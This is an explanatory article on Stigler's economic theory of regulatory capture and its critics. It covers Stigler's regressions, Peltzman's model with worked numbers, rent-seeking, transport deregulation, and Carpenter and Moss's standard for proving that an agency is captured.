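# Stigler's economic theory of regulation and capture, and its later critics

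## What did Stigler claim about regulation, and what was his evidence?

The economic theory of regulation treats government rules for business as the result of a trade, in which politicians supply rules to organized groups in return for votes and money. George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1982, set out the theory in a 1971 article, and most academic discussion of regulatory capture goes back to it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later defined capture as a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Earlier writers used the word more loosely, for almost any agency that ends up serving the firms it oversees.

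Stigler argued against the public-interest theory, the view that regulation exists to correct market failures for the public's benefit. A market fails, in this sense, when a monopolist can overcharge, when a factory does not pay for the smoke it puts out, or when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace the view to the British economist Cecil Pigou and describe the regulator it imagines as a benevolent planner. The theory's clearest case was utilities such as electricity, where one network is cheaper than two and its owner therefore faces little competition. A commission was supposed to keep the price near cost. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993) that economists before 1962 broadly agreed that commissions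 succeeded in this, though nobody had checked.

### Doubts before 1971

Political scientists had started to doubt it earlier. Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, told the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator that Congress created in 1887. Farmers and commercial shippers, angry about railroad rates, had pushed for the law, and for three decades they backed the commission while the railroads fought it. That support shrank after the First World War. Shippers lost interest because the commission had ended the worst abuses, and farmers had less political influence as the country urbanized. The railroads, meanwhile, had decided that they could live with regulation. An agency needs more political support than opposition to keep its budget and powers, and Huntington argued that the commission turned to railroad managers for that support. In the 1890s,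 one railroad lawyer had predicted that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people." Still, on Huntington's account, the railroads gained influence over a commission that others had brought about.

Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, described this drift as a general "life cycle" in which commissions start out vigorous and, as they age, grow close to the industries they regulate. The historian Gabriel Kolko went further in 1963 and argued that big business had wanted much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century from the start. Neither account can be relied on as a general law, since Weingast (1978) compared both kinds of account with the budgets Congress voted for several agencies and tentatively found that groups other than producers had an influence that neither could explain.

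Economists paid more attention to a regression in Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), which compared electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no commission. The regression related price to income and urbanization (which affect demand), to fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power (which affect cost), and to whether the state regulated. Prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5 percent, and the difference was statistically weak. Commissions issued many orders, but Stigler and Friedland called these "conclusive proof, not of effective regulation, but of the desire to regulate" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

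That finding has not held up well. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, noted that Stigler and Friedland's own estimates show no effect on rates in 1912 but rates about 10 percent lower in 1937, which suggests that regulation slowly came to favor consumers. In an essay in the Chicago Booth Review, he reports that they had also miscoded the variable marking regulated states and used common logarithms instead of natural ones. When he reran the key regressions on the original data with the coding corrected, he found that regulation lowered the price by about a fourth. That estimate is statistically weak, so it isn't good evidence that the commissions worked, and later work is less favorable to regulation. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that prices fell more slowly in states that adopted regulation before 1917, a result that Lyon and Wilson (2012) took as their starting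 point in *Capture or contract?*. Using industry censuses from 1902 to 1937, they found that utilities became substantially less inclined to invest once state commissions replaced city franchises, and they read this as support for capture.

For much of the 1960s, Stigler thought that regulation mostly did nothing. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's story of bringing Stigler a dissertation showing that federal deposit insurance had sharply cut the rate at which new banks opened. Stigler sent him away for another six months to find "the right answer." Peltzman never found it, and Stigler eventually gave in. Other studies found similar effects. William Jordan surveyed them in 1972 and concluded that regulation made little difference where the industry was already a monopoly, but typically raised prices and cut output where firms would otherwise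 have competed. If he was right, regulation did have an effect, but it benefited sellers, and economists wanted to know why.

### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claimed that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but said that the same theory would explain them. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture." "Capture" suggests that somebody has taken over an agency, as in Huntington's history, while "acquired" suggests that the industry helped obtain the regulation.

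The state has the power to coerce, which no firm has, and Stigler listed four uses of that power that an industry might want. The most obvious is a subsidy. American airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. The second is control over the entry of new rivals, which he expected every industry with enough political power to seek. The number of federally licensed interstate motor carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,933 in 1966, even though freight grew enormously and thousands of hopeful truckers applied for new certificates every year. Third, an industry may want the state to hold down substitutes for its product and encourage complements. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. Fourth, it may want the state to fix prices, because controlling entry may not be enough to keep profits up. In trucking,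 for instance, a firm that already has a license can add trucks and undercut the others.

Not every industry can use these favors. No government could restrict the supply of domestic servants or stop people from sharing cars instead of taking the bus, and nobody can fix the price of used cars when no two are alike. Stigler thought that an industry able to use the favors would generally prefer control of entry to money, and he used the oil industry to show why.

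At the time, the United States used quotas to limit imports of foreign oil. By Stigler's figures, the quotas cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, though the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. The official reason was national defense, but a tariff would have protected domestic supply just as well and raised money for the Treasury. Confusion is another possible explanation, since consumers cannot easily see what a quota costs them. Stigler's own explanation was that a cash subsidy would attract new refiners, shrinking each firm's share until refining was no more profitable than any other business. A quota gives existing refiners a rent, meaning an income above what competition would allow, and prevents newcomers from competing it away. Stigler expected owners of oil wells to be just as happy with a tariff or cash, because newcomers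 cannot create more oil land. He offered all this as an illustration of how to reason about regulation, and gave no evidence that refiners had ever weighed a quota against cash.

### How a small group wins

Consumers of oil vastly outnumber refiners, and Stigler thought that voters would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote. The second half of his theory is about why such a vote never happens, and so why a democracy would agree to the quotas.

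Stigler began by comparing voting with shopping. A traveler who prefers trains to planes registers that choice immediately by buying a train ticket. Political decisions bind everyone, so everyone has to decide at the same time, and it would be far too expensive to hold a national vote whenever some citizens had a view on railroads versus airlines. Voters therefore choose representatives every few years and give them wide discretion over hundreds of matters at once. Someone who never travels has the same vote as a shipper whose business depends on freight rates.

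Under these conditions most people have little reason to learn about any one policy. Anthony Downs had made this point in 1957. Economists call it rational ignorance when a voter chooses not to study an issue because learning about it would take more effort than the stake is worth. The oil quotas cost roughly 200 million Americans $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Most people would have had to spend time worth more than that to work out how the quotas operated and which candidates would end them, and a single vote would not have ended them anyway. But a refiner had enough at stake to justify hiring someone to follow the issue full time.

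Even when firms know their interest, somebody has to pay for the lobbying, and a favorable law benefits firms that contributed nothing as much as those that paid. This is the free-rider problem, which Mancur Olson had analyzed in 1965. A handful of large firms can overcome it more easily than millions of consumers can. Stigler wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behavior, and he only conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign.

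The seller in this market is a political party, which needs votes and resources. An industry can supply both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers, and efforts to rally supporters and quiet opponents. Stigler guessed that so many politicians are lawyers because any company can send work to a congressman's law firm, whereas a congressman who was a physician would have to take a bribe. A legislator who refused to grant any special favors would face ten industries determined to replace him, while most of the people he had saved a few dollars each would not notice. Competition between parties limits what they can demand for their favors, since an industry or a voter can turn to another party if one demands too much.

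Peltzman later described the process as an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else, and then built a model in which several groups share the benefits. Stigler thought economists who criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring railroads might as well criticize a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, people would have to change its sources of political support and what its commissioners were rewarded for.

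Stigler gave three reasons why even an industry that wins regulation does not get everything a private cartel would want. Small firms have votes and friends in Congress out of proportion to their output, so they get more than their share. Under the oil program of late 1959, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input of petroleum, and the percentage fell steadily with size, to 3.8 percent for the largest. Regulatory procedure also adds costs. One study he cited found that the expense and delay of federal review made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state. Finally, outsiders gain influence over the industry's decisions, so small towns get television channels that do not maximize the industry's revenue, and railroads have trouble closing lines that lose money.

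### The truck test

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. The railroads' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served only one could carry 14,000.

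For the country as a whole he asked whether three things predicted a state's limit. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so he counted the trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers. Railroads lost most to trucks on short trips, so he took the average length of a railroad freight haul, expecting laxer limits where hauls were long. The public had an interest in roads that heavy trucks would not ruin, so he took the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, with the limit in thousands of pounds, the estimated equation was:

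limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × (farm trucks) + 0.0287 × (rail haul in miles) + 0.2641 × (percent good roads)

An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. All three variables were statistically significant, and together they accounted for half of the variation between states (R² = 0.50).

The equation for six-wheel trucks, which covers 46 states, is much weaker, with an R² of 0.24. Stigler wrote that the three explanatory variables were significant, without distinguishing between the two equations. But his table gives road quality a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of only 1.15 in the six-wheel equation, well below the usual threshold of about 2. This error hurts his theory less than one might expect, because the railroad variable is significant in both equations and road quality was the variable he had included to represent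 the public.

Stigler's test has larger problems. Road quality does predict the weight limits for four-wheel trucks, which is consistent with the public-interest theory. The railroad result may also have an explanation other than lobbying. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter, point out that hauls are long where people live far apart, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. A sparsely settled state might therefore allow heavier trucks even without railroad lobbying. In addition, the regulated industry was trucking, and the weight limits hurt it. The test is relevant to whether powerful groups use the state against their competitors, which is part of the theory, but it can hardly show that industries acquire their own regulation.

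### The licensing test

Occupational licensing fits the thesis more directly, because a license keeps newcomers out of the licensed trade itself. Stigler examined what predicted the year in which each state first regulated entry into each of 11 occupations, from beauticians to veterinarians. He reasoned that an occupation should win licensing sooner where it made up a larger share of the workforce, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities, and so could organize more easily.

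The results were poor. R² ranged from 0.007 for embalmers to 0.329 for veterinarians, so even the best regression left two thirds of the variation unexplained. Stigler counted nine of the 22 coefficients as significant, all with the expected sign, though that count must include one with a t-value of 1.70. He called the results "not robust" and blamed the crudeness of the data. For example, he had measured barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. When he pooled the occupations, urbanization was highly significant, with a t-value of 4.00, but size was not, at 0.59. The number of votes an occupation had therefore does not seem to have helped it get licensed early. On the pooled estimate, an occupation whose members all lived in large cities would have been licensed about twelve years before one whose members all lived outside them.

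Stigler claimed only "a modicum" of additional support from a looser comparison of licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. Members of the licensed professions had higher incomes and worked less often for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing because they would pay the higher wages. But neither a profession's size nor its urbanization was related to whether it was licensed, although one of the two had been related to licensing within occupations.

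Public-interest theory could also explain the pattern of licensing. Licensing might protect customers who cannot judge a dentist or pharmacist for themselves, and Carrigan and Coglianese observe that this protection would be most needed in cities and wherever many people buy and sell the service. Stigler's theory predicts early licensing in the same places. He had no evidence on the quality of services before and after licensing, or on who had pressed for the laws, either of which could have helped distinguish the two explanations.

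Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, calls these the most basic of regressions, with no robustness checks. Better statistics would have solved only some of the problems. At most, the two tests show a correlation, with rules tending to suit certain organized groups better in states where those groups were stronger or had more at stake. Neither test measures how much an industry gained from its regulation or whether the public lost. A claim about regulation "as a rule" also requires evidence of how often industries acquire the regulation they live under, and two fields of state law cannot provide that.

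## Why does a regulated industry not get everything it wants?

Stigler knew that regulated industries get less than a private cartel would want, but he treated the shortfall as a set of side effects. Peltzman made it the main result of his 1976 model, in which a politician who gave an industry everything it wanted would win fewer votes than he could by giving it less.

Peltzman began by restating Stigler's argument as a politician's choice of how many people to favor, how much money to transfer to them, and how much they must spend on placating the people who pay. The politician stops when one more dollar transferred would lose as much support among the payers as it wins among the recipients. The resulting tax is always lower than the one that would raise the most money, so even an industry with no rival for the politician's favor gets less than it could in principle extract. Because payers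 differ from one another, the politician may also gain by giving some consumers a low price to bring them into the winning coalition, and by taxing some producers. Peltzman's version weakens Stigler's conjecture that the cost of organizing keeps winning groups small, because some effects of a higher cost shrink the group and others enlarge it.

### The price a politician would choose

Peltzman then applied the idea to a regulator who sets a price and controls entry. Political support, M(p, π), decreases with the price p and increases with the industry's profit π. The regulator cannot set price and profit independently, because profit depends on the price and on production costs c: π = f(p, c). Profit rises with the price up to the monopoly price, then falls.

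Suppose that the regulator raises the price slightly. For each dollar of increase, profit grows by f_p (the slope of the profit function), and this wins support of M_π × f_p. Consumers' displeasure changes support by M_p, which is negative. The regulator has no reason to move the price further once the two effects cancel:

M_π × f_p + M_p = 0, or M_π = −M_p / f_p

In words, an extra dollar of profit must win exactly as much support as a price cut that costs the industry a dollar. Since M_π is positive and M_p is negative, f_p must be positive, so profit would still rise if the price did. At the monopoly price f_p is zero, so the political price must be lower. Near the monopoly price, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing and pleases every customer.

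A regulator also keeps the price above the competitive level as long as it gains more support from the industry's first bit of profit than it loses from the price increase. Peltzman wrote that a regulator would side wholly with consumers only if additional profit brought it no support. That condition is stricter than necessary, since the regulator would also side wholly with consumers if the first bit of profit brought it less support than the price increase lost.

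In an example with invented numbers, consumers buy 100 − p units at price p, each unit costs 20 to make, and support is M = π − p²/2. Profit, π, is then (p − 20)(100 − p), and its slope is 120 − 2p. M_π is 1 and M_p is −p, so the condition becomes 1 = p / (120 − 2p), which gives a price of 40. The table compares this price with three others. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

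| Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Support M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competitive) | 0 | 3,200 | −200 |
| 40 (political) | 1,200 | 1,800 | 400 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 60 (monopoly) | 1,600 | 800 | −200 |

The industry keeps three quarters of the monopoly profit. It would like the other 400, but consumers would lose 1,000 if it got them.

This simple M shows how a regulator splits the gains, but not how producers and consumers share a shock. If the industry faces a new fixed cost of 300, the political price stays at 40 and the firms bear the whole loss, because in M a dollar of profit is worth the same to the politician whether the industry is rich or poor. For the loss to be shared, each extra dollar of profit must add less political support than the last. If support is instead 69.3√π − p²/2, the price still starts at 40, but the same fixed cost raises it to about 41.5, so profit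 falls by only about 243 and consumers cover the rest.

### Predictions, and one awkward set of airfares

With diminishing returns, regulation should protect an industry in bad times and favor consumers in good ones. Peltzman therefore saw no contradiction between American antitrust law and the New Deal's industry codes, under which producers fixed prices. He thought the same political calculation favors producers more in a depression. He also expected regulated firms to be less risky for their owners. Railroad and utility stocks became somewhat steadier after regulation began, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

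The theory also predicts which industries attract regulation. In the illustration, a politician who begins regulating a market where the price is either 20 or 60 gains 600 in support by moving it to 40. If a few large firms have already settled on a price of 50, the gain is only 150. Politicians should therefore be more likely to regulate natural monopolies, such as railroads and telephones, and highly competitive trades, such as trucking and taxicabs, than the oligopolies in between. Peltzman acknowledged that this does not explain why governments leave so many competitive shops and manufacturers alone.

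Cross-subsidies, in which some customers pay extra so that others can pay less than their service costs, had been a problem for Stigler's theory. Richard Posner, a legal scholar at Chicago, objected early on that regulators made railroads run passenger trains that the companies were eager to drop, according to Brookings Papers on Economic Activity's *Summary of the Papers* (1989). An industry in full control of its regulator would not have accepted that. In Peltzman's model, a vote-seeking regulator would require such cross-subsidies. The model also implies that customers who are expensive to serve should pay less relative to cost than customers who are cheap to serve.

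Peltzman tested his model on airfares, which the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled. Long flights cost less per mile than short ones, so in his model the regulator would mark up long flights more. An ordinary cartel would also raise the markup with distance up to about 600 miles, because short flights compete with cars and trains, but would have little reason to keep raising it after that. In 1968 data on 29 routes, the markup rose at the same rate on both sides of 600 miles, as Peltzman's model implied. By 1974 the pattern had vanished. The board had adopted cost-based fares, and fares on the shortest routes had more than doubled while those on the longest had risen by less than 30 percent. Peltzman conceded that his model could not explain why a regulator would give up political support like this.

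He also took as given the relative power of consumers and producers, which the shape of M represents, much as economists take a shopper's tastes as given. The model is therefore better at predicting how regulation responds to a change in costs or demand than at predicting which group gains more in the first place.

### Chicago and Virginia on waste

Two groups of economists developed these ideas, and both treat politics as exchange among self-interested people. The Chicago school, which includes Stigler, Peltzman, Posner and Gary Becker, mostly studies who wins. The Virginia school of James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and Robert Tollison focuses more on the rules under which people compete for favors and the resources they use up competing.

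Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, argued that the waste a policy causes limits how much a winning group can gain. In the illustration, raising the price from 20 to 40 costs consumers 1,400 and gives producers 1,200. Raising it from 40 to 60 costs consumers another 1,000 but gives producers only 400. The difference is deadweight loss, which nobody receives. As it grows, the losers have more reason to fight for each dollar and the winners have less. Becker inferred that competition between pressure groups favors less wasteful transfers, and that regulation is most likely where it also corrects a market failure. This would explain why most competitive trades are not subject to price regulation, but it makes the regulation of trucking harder to explain.

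Toke Aidt showed that Becker's argument holds only if every group is organized and active, an objection that Hillman and Ursprung (2016) report in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*. Taxpayers are often neither, so a wasteful policy can win. Its recipients may even prefer it to a less wasteful one. According to *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the American Political Science Review, farmers may choose price supports over cheaper forms of aid because price supports keep people in farming, and a larger farm population has more political power. The oil quotas Stigler discussed are a similar case, since they cost consumers about twice what they were worth to the industry.

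Tullock thought that economists had been measuring the wrong loss. In the 1950s and 1960s, studies of American monopoly put its deadweight loss at less than a tenth of one percent of national output. They left out the monopolist's profit, treating it as a transfer from consumers to the firm. But as Tullock (2003) explains in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, a firm will spend $99 to gain a monopoly worth $100. If the money goes to lobbyists and lawyers, their work produces nothing that consumers want. In the illustration, the deadweight loss at a price of 40 is only 200, but if firms spend the whole 1,200 of profit to get and keep their regulation, the waste is 1,400 and the industry gains nothing from the rule.

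Tullock published the idea of rent-seeking in 1967, after three journals had turned it down. Two rejected it as wrong, and at the third, Stigler wrote that it was already well known. Anne Krueger independently developed much the same theory in 1974 and gave it its name.

The share of a rent lost this way is uncertain. In a simple contest where each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, Hillman and Ursprung show that n equal competitors together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, so two use up half of it and ten use up 90 percent. Yet Tullock noticed that rent-seeking in the United States looked much smaller than this. He explained the difference partly by free riding, which holds down what an interest group spends, and partly by politicians' need to hide their favors. A city that wants to help bus drivers may run nearly empty routes, because voters would notice a large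 raise. The drivers receive less than the policy costs, so there is less to compete for, but the city wastes money on the buses. This directly challenges Becker, since the wasteful policy survives because it is harder to see.

Hillman and Ursprung argue that Becker could conclude that political transfers are efficient only because he left out lobbying costs, although he wrote in 1985 that a full measure of efficiency should subtract them. Economists of the Virginia school are more inclined to ask whether politicians should have so much to give away. In 1980, for example, Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan asked whether a constitution should limit the power to tax.

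### Threats and alliances

The two schools were never isolated from each other. Posner credited Tullock with the rent-seeking idea in 1975, and Tollison published in Chicago's *Journal of Law and Economics*. Two later ideas draw on both schools.

The first came from Fred McChesney, a law professor who thought economists had made politicians too passive. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, gives the example of a proposed $1 tax on a six-pack of beer. Brewers would sell less and lose part of the income that repays their investment in plants and brands, so they would pay politicians up to the amount of that loss to drop the proposal. Revenue from the tax would go to the Treasury, while payments to stop it would go to campaign funds. McChesney calls this rent extraction. The analysis of costs and supply is standard Chicago economics, and the politician acting for personal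 gain is familiar from Tullock's work.

If McChesney is right, some of the money that industries give to politicians buys no favors and only keeps the industries where they already were. Contribution records alone cannot be used to distinguish these payments from those that buy favors. In a review for the Independent Institute, D. Eric Schansberg pointed out that the theory doesn't explain why companies, which know when a politician is extorting them, don't fund a challenger. He considered two answers, that challengers have too little chance of winning or that they would behave the same way in office, and found neither fully satisfying.

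Bruce Yandle took the second idea from his time as a government economist. While reviewing proposed regulations in the late 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared such cases to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut. He thought groups seeking private gains through regulation do best when the rule addresses a genuine public concern.

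An industry that needs moral allies may also not get its first choice because it has to accept a rule those allies can defend. The alliance complicates the evidence too. An industry's profit from a rule does not show that the industry was responsible for it, since its allies might have won the rule on their own.

### Transport deregulation as a test

Between 1975 and 1980 the United States began to dismantle some of the regulation that Stigler's followers cited most often. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and greatly loosened the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over trucking and railroads in 1980. The industries' loss of this regulation is hard to explain if they had obtained it and ran it for their own benefit.

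In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, Peltzman (1989) answered that regulation should end when there is too little left to divide. His best case was the railroads, which regulation had once protected from competition. Trucks took much of their freight, and truckers and their union, the Teamsters, then claimed more and more of the benefits of regulation. By the early 1970s the railroads were losing money from regulation, and several went bankrupt.

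Peltzman thought the airlines fit this pattern too. Since they could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and the share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. By his account, regulation had been worth about 10 percent of revenue to the companies and their employees until the late 1960s, but by 1978 the companies were gaining nothing from it.

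Peltzman admitted that trucking did not fit the economic theory. Unionized truckers earned a wage premium of more than 30 percent, and it was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. Trucking doesn't support the public-interest theory either, because there had never been much sign of a market failure. Peltzman also looked at banking, stockbroking, oil and long-distance telephone service, and concluded that only the telephone case gave much support to the public-interest theory.

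In the discussion reported in Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, the economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine disputed Peltzman's reading of the evidence. They argued that railroads had lost money for years before deregulation, which leaves the timing of deregulation unexplained, and that the benefits of airline regulation were rising when it ended. If they were right about the airlines, the railroads are the only one of the three transport industries that supports Peltzman. Noll also complained that Peltzman had compared only two theories and left out other good ones, particularly theories based on how people vote.

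Ideas may have mattered as well. Noll writes in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* that the reforms of the late 1970s rested largely on economic research. Yandle gave some credit to rising energy prices and shifting populations, which made the old routes more expensive, but also to individuals such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board. The cost-based fares of 1974 lend this view some support, since the board had begun to follow economists' advice four years before Congress acted.

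Peltzman had seen an earlier attempt at freight deregulation fail. In his retrospective for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he recalls serving on a White House committee that considered the idea in 1970 and 1971. The truckers and Teamsters lobbied hard against it. The railroads and shippers stood to gain but did not lobby for it, even though the largest railroad had just gone bankrupt. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most members of Congress had truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts, and the plan went no further. In 1975 Ford, by then president, asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months.

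Peltzman attributes the reversal to changed circumstances. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions of dollars to cover the losses of the railroad it had taken over. This account is more modest than the one he gave in 1989. Falling returns had weakened the old arrangement, but the railroads did not lead the effort to change it, and it took a recession, inflation and a budget problem to end it.

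In the same essay Peltzman concedes that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labor laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Companies learn to work with existing institutions, and a new regime makes that knowledge worthless. Once a regime exists, however, the industry is organized and well informed, and usually has a large say in how the agency operates. Peltzman therefore keeps Stigler's claim about how regulation operates, with the proviso that the industry has to bargain with other organized groups. He accepts that industries acquire their regulation, but only in some cases, and writes that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins or ends.

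## How can one tell whether an agency has been captured?

One cannot safely infer who wanted a regulation from who profits by it, because industries have often fought regulations and later done well under them. Stigler thought one could, and when he reprinted his article in a 1975 book, he added that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners and an organization that represents them is almost certain to find both.

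Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that a generation of economists followed Stigler's rule too readily. One of their examples concerns federal limits on cotton dust in workplaces. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they complied, and presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. But the limits could also have lasted because the public supported them, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

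Drug regulation shows that the rule can mislead. A 1962 law required American companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and it reduced innovation more at small firms than at large ones. By Stigler's reasoning, the large firms should have supported it, but Carpenter writes, in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, that the companies with the most to gain from this law and an earlier one in 1938 fought both hard.

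### A regulator with no favorites

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, went further and showed mathematically that established firms can have an advantage even if no firm has any political influence. His model describes an agency, much like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that must decide when to approve a new drug. Evidence of harm builds up during the review according to

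X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true danger, and σz(t) is random noise. The agency keeps revising its estimate of μ as the data come in. Delay is costly because patients want the drug. Approval is risky because the agency cannot undo the damage to its reputation if the drug turns out to be dangerous.

The agency does best to approve the drug once its estimated danger falls to a threshold. With unlimited data, the threshold would be δA, where A is the political payoff from approval and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. The threshold is lower when data are limited, because further data might change the agency's mind. The agency gains more by waiting when it is more uncertain.

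After a firm has submitted many drugs, the agency has a good idea of how carefully the firm works. The agency is therefore less uncertain about the firm's next drug and approves it sooner, on average. Large, old firms submit more drugs, so they wait less. This advantage can outweigh a somewhat worse than average safety record.

A simpler example, which is not Carpenter's own model, shows how more data can help a firm. Suppose a regulator approves a product only if its expected failure rate is at most 7 percent. Before seeing any data, the regulator considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely (a uniform prior). After f failures in n trials, the expected failure rate is (f + 1)/(n + 2).

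An incumbent, a firm already in the market, has had 5 failures in 100 trials. The estimate is 6/102, or 5.9 percent, and its product passes. An entrant has had 1 failure in 20 trials, which gives 2/22, or 9.1 percent, and its product fails. Both products failed in 5 percent of their trials. The incumbent would have passed even with 6 failures, at 6.9 percent. The entrant could pass with 3 failures in 60 trials, but it would have to pay for the additional trials. In Carpenter's model, the less familiar firm can be at a disadvantage even when the estimates are equal, because the agency has more reason to keep waiting.

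Carpenter also found that the first drug to treat a disease has an advantage. Patients press the agency hardest when they have no treatment, and the pressure to approve another drug falls once some of them have one that works. The first drug can therefore get a faster review than later drugs, even if the later ones are somewhat better. This also tends to favor large firms, which can more easily afford to enter a new market early.

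None of this proves that the FDA is neutral, and political influence could add to the advantage of firms the agency already knows. The model also assumes that firms submit drugs at a steady rate whatever the agency does. But it suggests ways to tell familiarity from capture. If familiarity explains the advantage, a firm's size should make little difference once researchers account for how many drugs it has submitted before. The first drug for a disease should also gain most where patients are well organized, whereas capture theory predicts that the gain depends on how well producers are organized. Carpenter reports that in a later study he and his colleagues found that the FDA's behavior fit his model far better than Stigler's.

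### What a claim of capture has to show

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an agency is captured only if the industry has repeatedly and intentionally turned regulation away from the public interest. This sets a high standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

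Carpenter and Moss do not say how to measure the public interest. It might be what democratic majorities repeatedly ask for, or what a cost-benefit analysis recommends. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes of laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This standard is easier to apply, but it cannot detect an industry's influence over Congress itself. It would not have helped with Stigler's examples, truck weight limits and occupational licensing, which came mostly from state legislatures.

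The industry's part is usually the hardest to prove, because an industry can gain from a regulator's mistake, from coincidence, or from a rule that also serves the public. The political scientist Nolan McCarty adds that an agency may depend on companies for technical information, so that its decisions favor them even though it is trying to serve the public. Evidence that an industry wanted to influence an agency doesn't prove that it did. Historians have often cited the railroad lawyer's prediction about the Interstate Commerce Commission, but it shows only what he expected.

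The definition covers more than the entry-barrier capture that concerned Stigler, in which an industry obtains rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which an industry gets an agency to weaken, delay or drop rules that cost it money. One possible example came in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss believe that corrosive capture is now the more common kind. If so, deregulation can result from capture as well as remedy it.

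They also separate weak capture, which leaves a regulation less useful than it should be but still worth having, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or with a new regime. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this as a formula. Let B be a regulation's benefit, K its cost, C the loss caused by capture, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth keeping. Capture is strong when

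C > B − K − η

If B is 100, K is 40 and η is 0, the cutoff is 60. Capture is weak if it causes a loss of 30, because the public still gains 30, and strong if it causes a loss of 70, because the public is then worse off by 10.

The same loss can amount to weak capture in one regulation and strong capture in another. If the regulation cost 80 instead of 40, a loss of 30 would make it harmful. Capture could also be strong while the regulation still does some good. If a replacement would yield a net benefit of 40, one could set η at 40, and the original regulation, with its remaining net benefit of 30, would no longer be worth keeping. The formula helps in deciding what to do about capture but not in detecting it. To estimate C, a researcher has to know what the regulation would have achieved without the industry's influence, which is the hard part.

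### Three agencies

Carpenter and Moss think that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old airline regulator, comes closest to meeting their standard. Many people argued that its rules did not serve the public. At a 1975 Senate hearing, a Justice Department official testified that regulatory agencies, including the board, generally used their discretion in favor of the companies they oversaw. But an official's opinion does not establish what the airlines did to cause this, and Carpenter and Moss write that "the proof remains elusive" on that point. Some evidence also weighs against complete control by the industry. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their volume, Wallach cites a 1985 history of deregulation by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, which found that the heads of the most heavily criticized commissions came to accept the criticism and began reforms before Congress did.

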